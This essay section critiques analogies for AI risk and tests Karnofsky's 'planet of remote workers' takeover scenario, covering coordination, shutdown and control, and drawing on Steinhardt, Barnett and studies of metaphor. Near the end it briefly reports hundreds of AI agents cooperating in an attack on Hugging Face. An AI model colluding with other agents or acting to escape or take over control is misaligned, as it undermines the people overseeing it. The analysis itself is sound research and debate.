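Arguments from amplified human minds rely mainly on the human anchor, which means reasoning about AI as if it were human. Steinhardt warns that such reasoning is very persuasive but has a mixed record at best. In the comments, he adds that humans are only one example and that people probably give that example too much weight by default. His essay therefore supports thought experiments in general better than it supports these eight.

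One reader thought this was too harsh on the human comparison, since humans are almost the only thinking things we know of. People who expected AI to work like a brain had also correctly predicted that it would need a long education. That is a fair point about how AI learns, but not about its motives. Another commenter usefully suggested being wary of any argument about motives that holds for most people but fails for psychopaths. The claim that an army of von Neumanns would spare humanity out of fellow feeling is one such argument, since some human minds lack fellow feeling and an AI could lack it too.

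Steinhardt also thinks that thought experiments tend to identify the big problems but get the details wrong. Early ones pictured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas he expected many systems with a range of abilities. "That Alien Message" has this fault, but Karnofsky's and Hanson's cases don't. He would like thought experiments to state their assumptions clearly, work out the consequences in detail and connect to current research. The three companies come close to this, and the slow-motion film is far from it. He disagrees with the Philosophy camp most about experiments on current systems. He thinks well-chosen ones can reveal a lot about future systems.

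His essay doesn't explain how to decide between conflicting anchors. With enough anchors, people could choose whichever one supports what they already believe.

### Barnett's golden retriever

Matthew Barnett made a similar complaint in 2024 about analogies for AI risk. He listed ten, including a sorcerer's apprentice and an engineered virus, and argued that people keep mistaking such comparisons for arguments. Cotra, for example, had compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could maul you as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee analogy shows that AI could turn on its makers, but gives no reason to think this is likely.

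Barnett accepts analogies for explaining an idea or conveying a picture. He thinks they can support a prediction only as evidence of how often something happens, and only if the speaker looks for every relevant example, including the inconvenient ones. Kokotajlo's conquistador analogy doesn't meet this standard because he never counted the expeditions that failed.

Barnett's substitution also works on Amodei's country. Fifty million people with the same abilities can sound like an invasion if they are described as geniuses who appear overnight, or like an economic boom if they are described as brilliant new graduates looking for work.

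Barnett wanted people to use detailed arguments instead of analogies. In his own picture of the future, which he called a straightforward extrapolation from current trends, people design AI systems to fill human roles, and the systems share our concepts and live among us. A critic replied that Barnett hadn't provided a model either, so his picture also depended on intuition, but with the reasoning hidden. Others argued that analogies quickly show where two people disagree, and that a speaker can guard against bias by offering a rival analogy as well. An analogy is often only one part of a longer argument, and refuting it doesn't refute the rest. Barnett could accept all of this and still ask for the rest of the argument without the chimpanzee analogy.

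Another defence of arguments from amplified minds is that some of them can become models. The Duplicator leads to a growth formula with three quantities that people can estimate, and the time chamber leads to Amdahl's law. By contrast, nobody can measure how closely an AI resembles a lion cub. One reader's rule of thumb was that analogies are weak evidence and should give way to models, but that comparing analogies is often a good first step towards building a model.

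Barnett has since argued from amplified humans himself. In their 2025 essay, he and his colleagues imagine people genetically engineering each generation to be smarter than the last, until the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. They argue that society would have more than one chance to make this safe, because problems would show up in the earlier, weaker generations. They expect AI to pass through similar stages, and give Microsoft as an example of something that is hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

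The point about stages is reasonable, but much of the reassurance comes from how slowly humans reproduce. Parents, teachers and doctors would have about 25 years to observe each generation before the next arrived. AI companies release new models within months of one another. Gradual progress gives people several chances only if they can find and fix the problems at each stage before the next begins.

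People who worry about AI can be inconsistent about analogies too. Some dismiss every reassuring precedent, arguing that advanced AI will be too different from anything before it. If they then cite Cortés or a planet of remote workers, they need to explain why those comparisons still hold.

### What metaphors do to judgement

Analogies can influence decisions even if they are poor evidence. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including an alien, a brain, a slave and a new kind of electricity. Maas also describes a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public health-style measures. The effect was limited, since a majority in both groups favoured law and order.

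Maas finds similar effects in policy. The US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. In his account, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different legal consequences. These histories are plausible, but nobody can test what would have happened with a different metaphor.

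*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) studied the metaphors that people themselves choose for AI, using more than 12,000 responses from a nationally representative US sample. These metaphors, along with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust in AI and slightly less of the variation in willingness to use it. This correlation doesn't show that metaphors change anyone's mind, because people who already distrust AI probably choose darker ones.

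Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Their 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording made almost no difference. When the researchers combined articles about language models and recommendation systems, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

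A separate group of 97 people read openly alarming articles about AI. Afterwards they viewed its effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to takeover, didn't clearly change. This part of the experiment had no comparison group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after reading, so that result is less convincing than the one about AI's effect on society.

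Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If so, the scenario a speaker describes, which is part of the substance, matters more than whether the speaker says that an AI "thinks". None of these studies tested any of the eight cases, and Critch's informal trial of his film is the nearest thing to a test. Researchers could easily run a proper one by telling half of the participants about 50 million geniuses who appear overnight as a country, telling the rest about 50 million who join existing companies over several years, and asking both groups which policies they support.

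### Four checks on a planet of saboteurs

Barnett's complaint about hidden assumptions suggests checking these arguments by naming the premises that come with the image but are never argued for. Hofstadter's advice suggests varying one detail at a time, and Greenblatt and Lifland's slow aliens suggest reversing the case. Steinhardt's respect for experiments suggests replacing imagined numbers with measured ones.

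Karnofsky's planet of remote workers is a good case to test because he draws a large conclusion from it. The planet has as many people as Earth, all highly skilled, and they are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

The hostility comes from the image of a distant planet, as Karnofsky admits. So does the unity, because listeners tend to picture the planet as one side in a conflict, although a real planet with eight billion people would probably have rival governments. The image also puts the population beyond our reach, whereas AI systems run on computers that people own. Without the hostility, the image is of eight billion skilled people looking for online work, which sounds more like Hanson's economy than a war.

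Of the details that can be varied, population size matters least. Any government would still worry about expert saboteurs if there were eight thousand of them instead of eight billion. Whether they are divided matters much more. If the planet had 200 governments that all sold services to Earth, and each would profit from exposing a rival's plot, a plan involving all of them would be very hard to keep secret.

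If the planet were reunited but Earth supplied its electricity, the threat would shrink, because we could cut the power. It would grow again if our banks and hospitals depended on the planet's work, since cutting the power would then hurt us too. Skills affect what kind of harm is possible. Saboteurs who are superb at breaking into computers but poor at judging what they find could do enormous damage without being able to govern.

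One way to reverse the case is to imagine a friendly planet whose eight billion people want to *protect* our civilisation, again using only the internet. Few listeners would expect them to end cybercrime, let alone war. Anyone who agrees, but still fears the hostile planet, is assuming that destruction is much easier than protection. That is often true, and it supports Karnofsky's claim that the hostile planet's people could do terrible harm. But he also thinks they could enslave or contain humanity. Ruling people for years, like protecting them, requires constant control, so the reversal weakens that part of his conclusion.

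We can also reverse the roles and imagine all eight billion of us trying to overthrow a distant world online. We have plenty of skill, but we would struggle to agree on a plan and keep it secret. Someone who expects AI systems to succeed where we would fail must believe they cooperate much better than people do.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 7 million digital workers, less than a thousandth of the imagined population. These workers can do only some of a remote worker's tasks. The best evidence on whether AIs would act together is the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, though only to pass a test.

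With these figures, the planet has only a city's population, 7 million workers of uneven skill. Counterparts of some of these workers have already joined forces against an outsider for a few days. If the population grew fivefold a year, as training runs have, it would pass eight billion in about four and a half years. Karnofsky's conclusion depends much less on the size of the population than on whether its members would come to share an aim for months or years, which can't be inferred from an attack that ended within a week.
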